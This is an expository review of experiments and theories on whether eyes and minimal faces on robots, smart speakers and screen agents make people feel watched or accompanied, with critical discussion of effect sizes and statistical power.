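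Feeling watched did not reliably lead to giving either. Students in Rotella's public condition felt more watched but gave no more, and across the experiment, how observed people felt was unrelated to how much they gave. Other research suggests that real observation makes people more generous when it has consequences. Rotella and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the correlation between being observable and giving was 0.25 when participants expected others to treat them differently as a result, but only 0.12 when they did not. A picture of eyes cannot have such consequences, and neither can the eyes on a simple device unless the user thinks the device records or reports what they do.

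Lv, Zhang and Shen (2025), in *Imagined eye cue increased altruistic behavior toward charity instead of stranger*, tested whether imagining eyes, without seeing a picture of them, makes people feel watched and act more altruistically. For one minute, participants imagined a pair of eyes watching them, imagined a flower in bloom, or tried to empty their minds. They then rated how strongly they felt watched and played two games. Among the 82 people in the analysis, the average rating out of seven was 5.07 after imagining eyes, 4.07 after imagining the flower and 3.43 after trying to empty their minds. Only the difference between the eyes and empty-mind groups was significant. As a second measure, participants estimated how many of 30 people would notice if they wore a T-shirt with a film star's picture on it. These estimates did not differ significantly between the groups.

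In an ordinary dictator game with a stranger, imagining eyes made no significant difference. In the other game, participants made 24 choices about whether to give up money so that a charity would receive some. Those who had imagined eyes agreed an average of 14.2 times, compared with 10.4 in the flower condition and 9.2 in the empty-mind condition.

Lv and colleagues estimated that the feeling of being watched accounted for only about 0.3% of the difference in giving between people who imagined eyes and people who emptied their minds. If the usual explanation were right, people who felt more watched would have given more, and this would account for the difference. Lv and colleagues suggest that the eyes instead reminded people of their own standards, such as the belief that one ought to support a good cause, which could happen without any concern for reputation.

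With only 82 people, this analysis could have missed a modest contribution from feeling watched. The rating is also hard to interpret, since some participants may have agreed that they felt watched because they had just imagined eyes watching them, as instructed. They may also have guessed that the experimenters expected them to be generous, although that would not explain why they were generous only to the charity.

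Of the four steps, detection therefore has the strongest support. Pictures of eyes probably also have a small average effect on behaviour, but the evidence that they do so by making people feel watched is poor. Researchers have rarely measured concern for reputation separately, so they cannot say whether eyes change behaviour by increasing it. Even if people behaved slightly better near a device with a minimal face, they might not feel that anyone was there.

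### Eye contact with a robot

Unlike a poster, a robot can look at a person and then look away, so researchers can compare direct with averted gaze while keeping the same face in front of the participant.

Kiilavuori, Sariola and colleagues (2021), in *Making eye contact with a robot*, had participants face either a person or NAO, a small humanoid robot with a rigid face and lights for eyes. Each sometimes looked at the participant and sometimes looked away. Direct gaze made participants sweat slightly more, a sign of arousal, and briefly slowed their hearts, a sign of attention. The robot's gaze had both effects, but it increased sweating less than the person's did. Eyes therefore do not have to look human for direct gaze to produce a bodily response. This response does not show that participants felt they had company, because people might also become more alert if a security camera turned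 to point at them.

Eye contact can also slow decisions. In *Mutual gaze with a robot affects human neural activity and delays decision-making processes*, Belkaid, Kompatsiari and colleagues (2021) had people play a strategic game against iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. Players took longer to choose when iCub looked at them beforehand than when it looked away. A mathematical model of their choices suggested that they were waiting for more evidence. Players who had mostly seen iCub look away were more likely to adopt a self-interested strategy. This second result is closer to the watching-eyes effect, but the players needed to predict iCub's next move, so its gaze might have affected them for reasons other than concern for their reputation.

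Researchers have also tested whether people's attention follows a robot's gaze. In *Gaze Cueing and the Role of Presence in Human-Robot Interaction*, Friebe, Samporová and colleagues (2022) had 42 people sit opposite either a real iCub robot or a simulated one on a monitor. In each of 80 trials, the robot looked straight at the participant for a quarter of a second, then turned its gaze to one of two lamps. A fifth of a second later, one lamp changed colour, and the participant pressed a key to indicate which. The robot looked at the lamp that would change only half the time, so its gaze did not predict the answer. Participants still responded faster on average when it had looked at that lamp (288 milliseconds) than when it had looked at the other one (298 milliseconds).

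A difference of ten milliseconds is too short to notice, but it suggests that people follow a robot's gaze even when they gain nothing by it. They may do so without regarding the robot as a social being, since a moving pointer might also draw their attention to one side. An experiment by Kompatsiari and colleagues, cited by Friebe and colleagues, is better evidence that eye contact matters. In it, iCub's gaze shifted people's attention only if the robot had first made eye contact with them. If the gaze worked only as a pointer, its effect would not obviously depend on where the robot had looked beforehand.

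Friebe and colleagues thought a robot in the room might have a stronger effect than one on a screen. The difference in response times was 14 milliseconds with the real iCub and 7 milliseconds with the simulated one, but with 21 people in each group, they could not distinguish the gap between these two figures from chance. People also did not rate the real robot as significantly more human-like, alive or likeable.

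## What happens when a simple face is put on a device, robot or screen

The experiments with iCub and NAO varied where the robot looked, but the robot always had a face. To find out what a face adds, researchers have to compare a machine with a face to one without, and both have to say the same words. Otherwise, a warmer greeting could explain why people respond differently to the two machines.

### Four lights on a smart speaker

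Schneiders, Papachristos and van Berkel (2021), in *The Effect of Embodied Anthropomorphism of Personal Assistants on User Perceptions*, came close to testing a minimal face. They 3D-printed three versions of a smart speaker with the same height, colour, material and number of lights. The plain version had four lights in the middle, and the second had them rearranged to suggest a face. The third, which one person described as a "Box with eyes and cute tiny little arms", looked more human still.

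The team showed pictures of the devices to 26 people, who rated each from 1 ("Not anthropomorphic") to 9 ("Very anthropomorphic"). The plain device averaged 1.38, the one with the face 5.54 and the one with arms 7.73. Several people said the plain device reminded them of a Wi-Fi router.

Rearranging four lights moved the average rating by half the scale, although the device with the face was also a centimetre narrower. But the rating may show only that people recognised that the lights were meant to be a face. A definition of anthropomorphism stayed at the top of the page and mentioned objects "made to resemble human form", so anyone who saw the face had good reason to give it a high score. The same people filled in a five-item questionnaire on how human-like each device seemed. On its five-point scale, the face raised the average from 1.87 to 2.68, only a fifth of the available range.

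In a second study, 150 people recruited online each watched six short videos of someone using one of the three devices. The user asked it to turn on a lamp, play music or set a reminder, and it succeeded in three videos and failed in the other three. The soundtrack was the same for every device. Afterwards, the viewers gave these average ratings:

| Rating | Plain device | Face made of lights | Face and arms |
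|---|---|---|---|
| Overall goodness | 5.92 | 5.79 | 6.21 |
| Intelligence | 3.66 | 3.31 | 3.73 |
| Likeability | 3.91 | 3.65 | 3.99 |
| Usefulness and ease of use | 5.79 | 5.33 | 6.15 |
| Looks and enjoyment | 5.90 | 5.35 | 5.86 |

The device with the face scored lowest on all five ratings. It scored significantly lower than the device with arms on intelligence, likeability and usefulness, but did not differ significantly from the plain device on any rating. The study therefore gives no good evidence that a face made of lights helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

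Schneiders and colleagues suggest that the device with arms did well because it had more social presence. However, they did not measure social presence in either study, and people watching a stranger talk to a device would find it hard to feel that they are with the device themselves. Viewers may simply have found the arms cute. Some people who saw the pictures called the face made of lights "Creepy" or "Evil", and another complained of its "Empty look". A friendlier arrangement of the same lights might have done better, so the result may be due more to this face's design than to minimal faces in general.

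The lights also showed the device's status, glowing steadily while it listened and blinking one after another while it processed a request. On the plain device this looked like an ordinary status display, but on the other two, parts of the face went on and off in turn, as no living face does. Huang and Moore (2024), who studied talking robots, recommend that the expectations created by a robot's appearance match its behavior. Schneiders and colleagues could have tested whether the blinking mattered by showing the status on a separate light instead of the face.

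### A robot head in place of a speaker

In the videos, viewers only watched somebody else use the device. Kontogiorgos, Skantze and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Embodiment and Social Eye-Gaze in Conversational Agents*, had 30 people work with the machines themselves. Each participant made spring rolls without a recipe, from a table of 20 ingredients, and had to ask an agent what to do next. They did this first with a human instructor and then with three machines, in an order that varied:

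- an Amazon Echo smart speaker
- a Furhat robot head, which has a human-like face projected onto it from behind, staring straight at the participant without moving
- the same head, turning to look at the participant and at the ingredients

The speaker and the heads used the same scripted lines, which a hidden researcher selected so that speech recognition errors would not affect the comparison. The moving head looked at the participant before it spoke, turned to each ingredient half a second before naming it, and looked back when it had finished. Participants did not need these movements to identify the ingredient, because the words were enough, as in "The cucumber is the green thing on the right".

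The team used motion capture to estimate from people's head movements how much of the time they were looking at the agent. These are the averages, adjusted for differences between participants:

| Moment | Smart speaker | Still head | Moving head | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before an instruction | 47% | 45% | 55% | 40% |
| During it, before the ingredient's name | 36% | 47% | 62% | 54% |
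| During it, after the ingredient's name | 18% | 20% | 45% | 21% |
| Just after the instruction | 25% | 21% | 26% | 23% |

The still head did not differ significantly from the speaker at any point. The moving head drew more looks than either of them during the instruction, and the difference was largest after the agent had named the ingredient. By then, people mostly looked away from the speaker and the still head, presumably towards the food, but they kept watching the moving head almost half the time.

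The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that there was no difference. Before the ingredient's name, people looked at the still head 11 percentage points more than at the speaker, and with 30 participants a real difference of that size could easily miss significance. The Furhat face is also far more detailed than two dots and a line. If it has little effect when still, a minimal face might have even less, but people may also find a motionless lifelike face odder than a drawn one.

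The comparison with the human instructor suggests that these percentages are a poor measure of social presence. After the ingredient was named, people looked at the moving robot head more than twice as much as at the human, but it seems unlikely that they felt a stronger sense of being with the robot. The comparison isn't fair, because the human always came first, when the task was new, but a simpler explanation for the difference is that a turning robot head was a novelty. Participants' head direction also can't show whether they were looking at the eyes, the mouth or the machine as a whole. Smilde and Mishra (2026), who used eye-tracking with the same kind of robot in *Are we seeing eye-to-eye?*, note that researchers still know relatively little about how people explore a robot's face during conversation.

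Participants took an average of 212.6 seconds to finish a recipe with the speaker, 217.2 with the still head and 232.9 with the moving head. They took significantly longer with the moving head than with either of the others, and about 10% longer than with the speaker. They did not seem to mind, since 69% preferred the moving head for the task, while 24% preferred the still head and 7% the speaker. Of the 18 people who described how the agents differed, two-thirds had not noticed that only one of the heads moved, yet most of them still preferred the moving head.

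The still head clearly beat the speaker only on preference, by 24% to 7%, and most people who wanted a face wanted the moving one. People were more used to smart speakers than to robots, so some may have chosen the head because it was new to them.

People also acknowledged the still head's instructions, with a word such as "okay" or "sure", about twice as often as the speaker's. They averaged 0.50 acknowledgements with the speaker, 1.06 with the still head and 1.00 with the moving one. Acknowledging an instruction is a social response, and movement made no difference to it here, so this is the experiment's best evidence that a face alone can change behaviour.

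The team later repeated the cooking task with 44 new people, comparing the speaker with the moving head and adding deliberate failures, such as a repeated instruction or an ingredient that wasn't on the table. People again looked more at the head, which was the only difference between the two devices that appeared both times. They acknowledged the head's instructions no more than the speaker's and took no longer with it. According to Kontogiorgos, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioural Responses to Robot Conversational Failures*, people reacted to a human-like robot's failures more with their eyes, and to a smart speaker's more with speech.

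### What movement adds to the comparison

Kontogiorgos and colleagues describe their result as a trade-off between speed and social facilitation, but they use the second term loosely, to mean attention and preference. Most participants had never made spring rolls, so the extra 20 seconds might be social facilitation in its usual sense, where company slows people down on a hard task. A more ordinary explanation is that people asked the moving head more questions than they asked the speaker, an average of 4.0 compared with 2.5, and the extra questions took time.

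Social facilitation is also an unreliable explanation for such results. Belpaeme, a robotics researcher, and colleagues tried several times to replicate old, established findings on social facilitation and failed. They warn that any weakness in the psychology carries over to the robot research built on it.

The design also lacks a moving machine without a face. It compares only a still machine with no face, a still face and a moving face. If the speaker had carried a small lamp that swung towards each ingredient before the speaker named it, people might have watched the lamp as closely as they watched the head. The movement, or its link to the task, would then explain the extra looking without any need for a face. Without this fourth machine, the design can't show how much of the effect depends on a face.

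None of these measures records whether people felt they were with someone. *The effects of anthropomorphism and non-verbal social behaviour in virtual assistants* (Kontogiorgos, Abelho Pereira and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper on the same experiment, also covers people's impressions. It reports a trade-off between task performance and how sociable the agents seemed, and concludes that a human-like design or non-verbal cues are not always an advantage. Sociability is closer to social presence than looking is, but people can judge a robot sociable as they might judge a film character, without feeling that they are with someone.

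*Effects of Different Interaction Contexts when Evaluating Gaze Models in HRI*, by Pereira, Oertel and colleagues, reports direct evidence on social presence, though the robot had a face in every condition. The study built on an earlier experiment in which adults solved a spatial puzzle with a robot and rated its social presence higher when its gaze responded to what they were doing. When the team repeated the experiment with children at a school, they did not find the same improvement. Responsive gaze can therefore raise reported presence, but apparently not for everyone or in every setting.

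### A poker player, an interviewer and a survey

Researchers had begun to compare on-screen interfaces with and without faces much earlier. Koda (1996), in *Agents with Faces*, built an online poker game in which people played against two computer-controlled opponents. One had a caricature of a woman's face, and the other, which Koda called the Invisible Man, had no face. Both followed the same strategy and ended with similar amounts of money.

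Twenty-five people rated two opponents from 1 to 7, one with a face and one without, called the Invisible Man. The opponent with the face was rated more likeable (5.08 to 3.72), more engaging (4.60 to 3.32) and more comfortable to play with (4.88 to 3.36). It did not seem more intelligent (3.64 to 3.80). People said they paid attention to the face but it did not distract them much. One man wrote that he had fallen in love with the caricature, and played for over two hours to keep seeing it.

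These large differences appeared even among people who said they were against giving software a human character. Several features of the game probably contributed to them. Players met both opponents, so the absence of a face was obvious, and the name "the Invisible Man" suggested that a face was missing. The drawn characters could also change their expression, so players may have liked them partly because they seemed to react to the game, which a still picture could not do.

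Of these exceptions, intelligence fits best with the rest of Koda's work. In a pilot study, people who saw only pictures expected the player with a human face to be cleverer than the one with a dog's face. People who had played against both rated them as equally clever. Koda concluded that once people have seen an agent perform, they judge its intelligence by how well it performs. People's impressions of the faces in the smart speaker pictures may also change once they talk to the device.

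A face can also be unwelcome. In *Using a Human Face in an Interface*, Walker, Sproull and Subramani (1994) gave people a questionnaire either as text on a screen or spoken by a synthetic face. People who answered the face spent more time, made fewer mistakes and wrote more comments. A stern version of the face strengthened all three effects, but people liked it less. Koda describes the face as that of a mean-looking old woman, and thought that its appearance and the nature of the task might explain why it was less popular than the poker player.

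Walker's team added a voice along with the face, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. It does show that a face people dislike may still make them try harder. Recording only effort or only liking would have hidden this, because the two measures suggest opposite conclusions about whether the face was a success. More effort also isn't clear evidence that people felt they had company. Spoken questions take longer to hear than written ones take to read, so people may take longer without trying harder.

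Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger (2003), in *Humanizing self-administered surveys*, tested faces without voices by adding photographs to a web survey. Some respondents saw a picture of a male or female researcher at several points, while others saw the study's logo. The survey included questions about sex and illegal drugs, which people tend to answer less honestly when a human interviewer asks them. If the photograph had made respondents feel that somebody was there to judge them, they should have admitted to less, but it had little effect on what they admitted. It did slightly affect their answers about the roles of men and women, which suggests that they had at least noticed who was in the picture.

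That is a better test than liking, because respondents had something to hide and no obvious reason to please the person in the photograph. It also used a real human face, which should have been more effective than a drawn one. However, the photograph showed someone who had designed the survey, and nothing suggested that this person was reading the answers as respondents gave them. A respondent could have recognised a researcher and still felt alone, just as someone could when looking at a company logo with two eyes.

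### Pictures for a chatbot

Unlike a survey, a chatbot replies, so a user might more easily connect the picture to the words. But experiments on chatbots often change several things at once. Schneiders and colleagues describe a study by Knijnenburg and Willemsen (2016) in which versions of an on-screen agent differed in both how human they looked and how human their phrasing was. People expected too much of the more human version, which made it harder for them to learn to use it efficiently. Those expectations could have come from the agent's appearance, its phrasing or both.

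*The Adaptation Paradox*, the 2025 study of companion chatbots, tested the picture separately from the chatbot's style of writing. Some users had no picture, some had a ready-made one and some generated their own. Generating a picture increased rapport, but users may also feel closer to a companion because they put effort into its appearance and had some control over it. For a minimal face, the comparison between no picture and a ready-made one matters most, because most people will meet an assistant whose face somebody else has chosen.

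Adding a face can also reduce people's trust in an agent. In *The Influence of Social Cues and Controlling Language on Agent's Expertise*, an agent tried to persuade people to change their choices in a game. Its advice came as text with no robot, from a robot with a few social cues, or from a robot with more. People picked the robot with the most cues as the most expert adviser, but they trusted the text most. Since the agent was trying to influence them, they may have been wary of anything that looked designed to persuade.

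The robot's body and behaviour changed along with its face, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of a face either. But it does show that social cues do not always raise all favourable judgements together. A designer who measured only perceived expertise would have concluded that adding a face was an improvement, even though people trusted the plain text more.

### How large the effect is

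In individual experiments, adding a face has done anything from raising likeability a lot to lowering it slightly. In *A meta-analysis of the impact of the inclusion and realism*, Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen (2007) reviewed 46 studies that compared interfaces with and without a visible human-like agent, and had enough data to analyze 25 of them statistically. Adding a face explained about 2.5% of the variance in the results.

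Variance measures how much people's scores differ from one another. If every user who saw a face gave one score and every user who didn't gave another, the face would explain all of the variance. Here it explains 2.5%, so nearly all the differences between users' scores have other causes, such as their mood or how generously they rate things in general. The figure does not mean that the face affects 2.5% of users.

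The figure is easier to picture as a difference between two groups. The correlation *r* between having a face and the score is the square root of the variance explained:

*r* = √0.025 ≈ 0.16

If the two groups are the same size, this converts to *d*, the difference between their averages in standard deviations:

*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²) ≈ 0.32

On a seven-point scale where scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, this is about half a point. Now pick one user at random from each group. If the face raises scores, and if the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the probability that the user with the face scores higher is:

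Φ(*d* / √2) = Φ(0.23) ≈ 0.59

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The user with the face would score higher in about 59% of such pairs, compared with 50% if the face had no effect.

A difference of this size would be useful to a company with a million users, but it is hard to detect in a laboratory. An experimenter would need about 150 people in each group for an 80% chance of finding it. The video study of smart speakers had about 50 people per device, which gives a chance of only about one in three. A study that small would often find no clear difference between the plain device and the one with a face, even if faces do have an average effect. However, the device with a face scored lower than the plain one, so a larger sample would have had to reverse the result to show a positive effect.

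Yee and colleagues also found significantly larger effects on questionnaires and interviews than on behaviour. Similarly, in the meta-analyses of agents and avatars, believing that a human was in control changed what people reported but not what they did. Demand effects could again be the reason, although the smart speaker's face received low scores despite any such effects.

But much of the behaviour in the meta-analysis was not social. Yee and colleagues give task performance and memory as examples. A person may feel accompanied by a face and still remember no more of a lesson, just as a friend sitting nearby may not help them learn vocabulary. Small effects on memory are weak evidence about whether a face makes people more polite, honest or generous, which are the responses that should change if they feel someone is there. The survey with photographs is a better test because it measured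 honesty, and the effect was slight.

In the meta-analysis, adding an agent had a larger effect than animating it to behave more realistically. This seems to contradict the cooking experiment, in which the still robot head did little and the moving one drew people's eyes. The choice of measure may explain some of the difference. Movement attracts the gaze, so a moving head has an advantage on a measure of looking that it would not have on a questionnaire about liking. The cooking experiment also had 30 participants, so it could have missed an effect of the still face as small as the average effect in the meta-analysis.

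The two kinds of movement may also differ. An animated figure on a screen can blink and nod regardless of what the user is doing. The robot head turned to the cucumber just before mentioning it, then looked back at the person who had to pick it up. An experimenter could test whether people respond to the motion or its timing by having the head make the same movements at the wrong moments. If people watched it just as much, they would be responding to motion, but if they watched it less, the timing would matter more than the movement. In that case, a designer might hold people's attention better with two dots that moved at the right time than with a detailed face that didn't.

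## Why people respond socially to what they know is a machine

The people who cooked with a motionless robot head knew that it was a machine, yet they acknowledged its instructions about twice as often as a smart speaker's. *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2023) calls this the "social artifact puzzle": people interact with robots as they do with humans or pets, while recognising that the robots are mechanical objects.

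Psychologists have proposed several explanations. People may be acting out of habit, without considering what the machine is, or a face alone may trigger a social response. They may be using what they know about themselves to make sense of something they don't understand. Or they may be playing along, as they do with a puppet. Any of these explanations could apply to a face made of two dots and a line, but they lead to different predictions about when people should respond to it, which people, and for how long.

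### Acting out of habit

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, argued that people apply social rules to computers mindlessly. They follow scripts, which are remembered sequences of behaviour for familiar situations, such as ordering a drink at a bar. Once a computer shows enough signs of being social, people follow the script for dealing with a person and overlook the evidence that no person is there.

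In one CASA experiment, a computer taught people some facts in either a male or a female voice. They later rated the male-voiced computer as knowing more about technology than about romance, and the female-voiced one as the reverse. Few of them would have said that computers have a sex. Nass and Moon concluded that anthropomorphism, by which they meant a sincere belief that the computer has human characteristics, could not explain such results.

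If these responses are habits, distracted people should respond at least as strongly as attentive ones, and people who stop to think should respond less. *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century* (Lombard and Xu, 2021) cites a study that fits the second prediction, in which analytical thinkers were less susceptible to a computer's flattery than people who relied on intuition. But it also cites a study in which some people laughed when a robot greeted them, so they had evidently noticed something odd.

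The explanation is harder to test on a minimal face, because Nass and Moon required "enough cues" without specifying how many. If two dots and a line had no effect, a supporter could reply that they were not enough. Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) argue in *Building a Stronger CASA* that gluing googly eyes to a stapler is not enough, because the stapler still gives no sign that it could be the source of a message. They add that shapes resembling eyes and a mouth may get a social response from a baby but not from an adult. If they are right, a drawn face might change how people respond to a speaker that talks but not to a stapler.

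### Whether a face is enough

Lombard and Xu accept that people often respond mindlessly, but they think some cues are more powerful than others. Their primary cues are a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice, and a human or animal shape, and they believe people evolved to respond to all of these. Secondary cues include size, movement, wording and a machine-like voice. They describe each primary cue as "sufficient but not necessary" to make people perceive a machine as a social being, while a secondary cue is neither. As evidence for the power of faces, they mention that people see faces in the fronts of cars.

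"Sufficient" is a strong word. In logic, a face is sufficient for a social response only if this is true:

For every encounter *x*, if *x* includes a face, then *x* includes a social response.

The claim that a face is sufficient but not necessary for a social response is false if even one encounter with a face produces no such response. "Not necessary" means only that people may also respond socially to a machine without a face, as Nass's students did.

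Counterexamples seem easy to find. Clark and Fischer describe a robot named Smooth that greeted people in the lobby of a Danish concert hall. It had a face and spoke to them, yet 22% did not return the greeting. Most people can also walk past a smiley face on a van without feeling that someone is there.

Lombard and Xu could answer that the people who ignored Smooth still perceived it as a social being, just as people do when they ignore a stranger's greeting. They say that this perception need not lead to social behaviour, and that people can have it without being aware of it. Someone who reported no sense of company would therefore not be a clear counterexample either. This makes the claim hard to refute with behavioural measures or questionnaires.

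Lombard and Xu could also answer that the circumstances were wrong, since two of their nine propositions state that responses depend on the context and the individual. But if a face prompts a social response only in the right setting and from the right person, it is not sufficient by itself. Perhaps they mean that it is sufficient in the way that striking a match is sufficient for a flame, if the match is dry and there is enough oxygen. That would be reasonable, but a chemist can list those conditions in advance, while Lombard and Xu name many possible influences, from self-esteem to the time of day, without specifying which are necessary.

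Unfriendly reactions might also count as social responses. When people find an almost-human robot eerie, Lombard and Xu take that as a sign that those people perceive it as social. Calling the smart speaker's face "Evil" might qualify too, since people don't usually think of a device like a Wi-Fi router as evil, but merely finding the face ugly would not.

A version of the claim that could fail would be about averages: among adults who notice the face, two dots and a line produce more social presence than the same marks scrambled, on a device with no other social cues. A small study that found no difference would not refute this. Suppose that the face really has no effect, and an experimenter wants an 80% chance of showing that any difference is smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. The number of people needed in each group is:

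*n* = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.2² ≈ 428

Here 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly ruling out a larger difference to 5%, and 1.282 gives the 80% chance. The smart speaker study had about 50 people per device and the cooking experiment had 30 in total, so even this version is not refuted by the finding that the still head did not draw significantly more looks than the speaker. However, the claim that a face helps on average is much weaker than the claim that a face is enough.

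### Reasoning from oneself

*On Seeing Human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) explains anthropomorphism with three factors. The first is people's knowledge of what it is like to be human. They start from this knowledge because they have little idea what, if anything, it is like to be a machine. The second is the wish to understand and predict things, which makes people more likely to see intentions in a machine that behaves erratically. The third is the wish for company, which is stronger in people who are lonely.

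According to the three-factor theory of anthropomorphism, a face matters because it makes a machine look more like a person, which brings knowledge about people to mind more easily. The theory also implies that the same simple face should have a stronger effect on a lonely owner than on one with many friends, and when the device behaves unpredictably than when it always does as expected. If neither loneliness nor unpredictability made any difference in a large sample, the theory would lose two of its three factors.

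Epley and colleagues tested the prediction about loneliness in 2008, using descriptions of five gadgets, including a pillow that gives hugs and Clocky, an alarm clock that rolls away so that its owner has to get up to turn it off. People rated how far each gadget had traits such as "a mind of its own", free will and emotions, and lonelier people gave higher ratings. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *On depicting social agents*, object that nobody literally believes a pillow has free will, so the participants must have been speaking metaphorically. They may be right, but that would not explain why lonelier people were more willing to use the metaphor.

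A more serious limitation is that Epley and colleagues set out to explain why people see human qualities in things. Seeing those qualities need not affect how people treat the things themselves, since a driver can think a car is stubborn and still kick it.

### Playing along with a puppet

Clark and Fischer argue that people treat a social robot as a depiction of a social agent, much as they treat a puppet or a statue. People can see a depiction in three ways. They can see Michelangelo's *David* as a piece of marble, as a representation of a man and, in their imagination, as David himself preparing to fight Goliath. Likewise, they could see a speaker with a face made of lights as a plastic box, as a representation of a character and, in their imagination, as the character itself. When the speaker plays "Good morning", its owner can know this is a recording and still imagine the character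 is greeting them.

People can switch quickly between treating a robot as a person and treating it as an object. When a robot named Smooth brought water to three Danes and played the word "Cheers!", a woman whom Clark and Fischer call Beth raised her glass and answered in English. She then spoke to her companions in Danish, which the robot had not used. Clark and Fischer point out that this would have been very impolite in front of a person. Beth also didn't seem bothered that Smooth had proposed a toast without having arms.

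Some people do not respond socially to a machine. In one of Fischer's experiments, participants guided the robot dog Aibo along a route by telling it where to go. Aibo's first words were "Yes, hello. How are you?" One participant replied that she was good and asked how Aibo was. Another waited for two seconds and said "Go straight." Clark and Fischer call people like the first participant players and people like the second non-players.

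The share of people who played along varied widely between studies. In a laboratory, 97% of participants aged 9 to 15 responded when a humanoid robot greeted them and offered to shake hands. In a concert hall, 78% returned a greeting from the robot Smooth, while only 40% returned one from a robotic wheelchair in another laboratory study. At a university, about half the people who typed messages to a robot receptionist began with a greeting, and they were also politer and more likely to make small talk than the rest.

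Clark and Fischer conclude that social responses cannot be automatic if people differ in their willingness to give them. This doesn't quite follow, because automatic responses can also vary between people. Bright sunlight makes only some people sneeze, for example, and they don't choose to. The studies also used different robots, settings and age groups, so we can't tell from the percentages how much of the variation was due to willingness.

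A better test would vary how researchers introduce the machine. Clark and Fischer distinguish pictures and statues, which usually represent someone in another place or time, from puppets and robots, whose characters people imagine to be present. The web survey's photograph of a researcher was of the first kind, which may be why it hardly changed what respondents admitted.

An experimenter could display the same face, made of two dots and a line, on identical talking tablets. The experimenter would tell one group that the face is a character called Pip, who will ask them some questions, and tell the other that it is the manufacturer's logo. If people are playing along, the group introduced to Pip should be more polite. If a face triggers a social response by itself, the introduction should matter much less.

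If Clark and Fischer are right, a minimal face should not be much of a handicap, since two buttons on a sock are enough to make a puppet. They note that people sometimes prefer abstract robots to more realistic ones. However, a character needs something to do, and a drawn face that never speaks or moves gives people little to play along with.

### Objections to the puppet explanation

Christoph Bartneck, a computer scientist, criticized Clark and Fischer's theory in a response published with their article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. He complained that the theory has too many concepts and no precise predictions, and that no experiment had shown it to work better than its rivals. The criticism was fair for the theory as a whole, though researchers could test parts of it separately, as in the example of the two tablets.

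Yochanan Bigman, Nicholas Surdel and Melissa Ferguson argued that a simpler explanation is enough. People attribute different amounts of humanity to other people, and change their minds about them during a conversation, so doing the same with robots is nothing special. But they conceded that this does not explain why people sometimes seem to suspend disbelief on purpose. They also suggested that the more mind people think a robot has, the less they might treat it as a depiction. If so, the puppet explanation could suit a device with two painted eyes better than it suits an advanced robot.

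In *Dancing robots*, Orgs and Cross argue that robots perform social interactions instead of depicting them. The robot Smooth did bring real water, and Beth drank from a glass of it. Clark and Fischer reply that a fictional character can take part in real activities. If a person plays football against a robot, the ball and the kicks are real even if the opponent is imaginary.

Several critics insisted that people see robots as real social agents. In their reply, Clark and Fischer define a genuine social agent as a living being that can interact socially with humans, and they argue that seeing something as real implies that it is not. Their definition excludes robots, but people may still mistake robots for social agents. A shopper who bumps into a mannequin and apologises has briefly mistaken it for a person, rather than pretended that it is one.

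Byron Reeves, who helped to found the CASA programme, argued that some reactions to media are too fast to involve pretence, as when a cinema audience feels its stomach lurch when the camera flies over a mountain ridge. Clark and Fischer accept this point and say that such reactions help to make depictions absorbing. Accepting it makes their theory more plausible but harder to distinguish from Nass and Moon's, because a fast, involuntary response to a face would be compatible with both.

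Asking people whether they were pretending may not reveal whether they were. Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, suspects that people have trouble observing such processes in themselves, so their answers may be incomplete or wrong. Clark and Fischer reply that people can stay absorbed in a character without reflecting on it, as they do when they read a novel. But a reader can at least say afterwards that the novel was fiction, while someone who has thanked a smart speaker may have no idea why they did it.

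### Believing that a human is in control

Researchers can also change what people believe about a figure without changing the figure. If people respond to cues out of habit, it should make little difference whether they think a human or a program controls the figure. In their threshold model of social influence, Jim Blascovich and colleagues argued instead that people always respond socially to a figure they believe a human controls, but respond to a program only if it behaves realistically enough. Clark and Fischer's theory also seems to imply some difference, because someone talking to a human through an animated figure does not have to pretend that anyone is there.

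In *Who's there?*, von der Pütten, Krämer and Gratch had 83 adults answer personal questions from a female character on a screen. The researchers told about half that the character was a software program and the rest that it copied another participant's head movements, but it was the same program for everyone. For about half of each group, the character nodded as they spoke. For the others, it only breathed, blinked and shifted its posture.

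What people believed did not significantly affect any of the six measures of social presence. Nodding affected one, mutual awareness, which averaged 3.67 with nodding and 4.33 without on a scale where lower scores mean more awareness. This is weak evidence for nodding, since six independent measures would give at least one false positive about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). In a 2010 article, the same team also looked at behaviour and impressions of the character. Nodding affected both, while belief made almost no difference to either.

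The character had a face, a voice and a body in every condition, and these cues may have been enough to prompt a social response whatever people believed. *Does Humanity Matter?* (Appel, von der Pütten and colleagues, 2012) therefore compared the character with plain text. Ninety adults answered three questions aloud, ending with "What has been the biggest disappointment in your life?" Some heard the questions from the character, which nodded as they answered, and the others read them in a text window. The researchers told half the participants that they were dealing with another participant and the other half that it was an artificial intelligence program. In fact, an experimenter in the next room triggered each question.

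Of 20 measures, four showed a significant difference:

| Measure | Comparison | Averages | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social presence (higher means more) | Believed human or believed program | 4.18 and 3.24 | 0.001 |
| Mutual awareness (lower means more) | Character or text | 2.73 and 3.69 | below 0.001 |
| Attention to the partner (lower means more) | Character or text | −0.25 and 0.30 | 0.010 |
| Negative impression of the partner (higher means worse) | Character or text | −0.22 and 0.23 | 0.036 |

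The *p* value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. Appel and colleagues counted three results for the character and one for belief, and concluded that Nass's approach explained social reactions better than the threshold model.

That count is misleading. With 20 measures and a 5% threshold, each comparison would produce on average one significant result by chance. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of measures, which gives 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. Only the first two results in the table meet that threshold, one for the character and one for the belief in a human. The correction is strict, especially when measures overlap, but the experiment hardly favours one explanation over the other.

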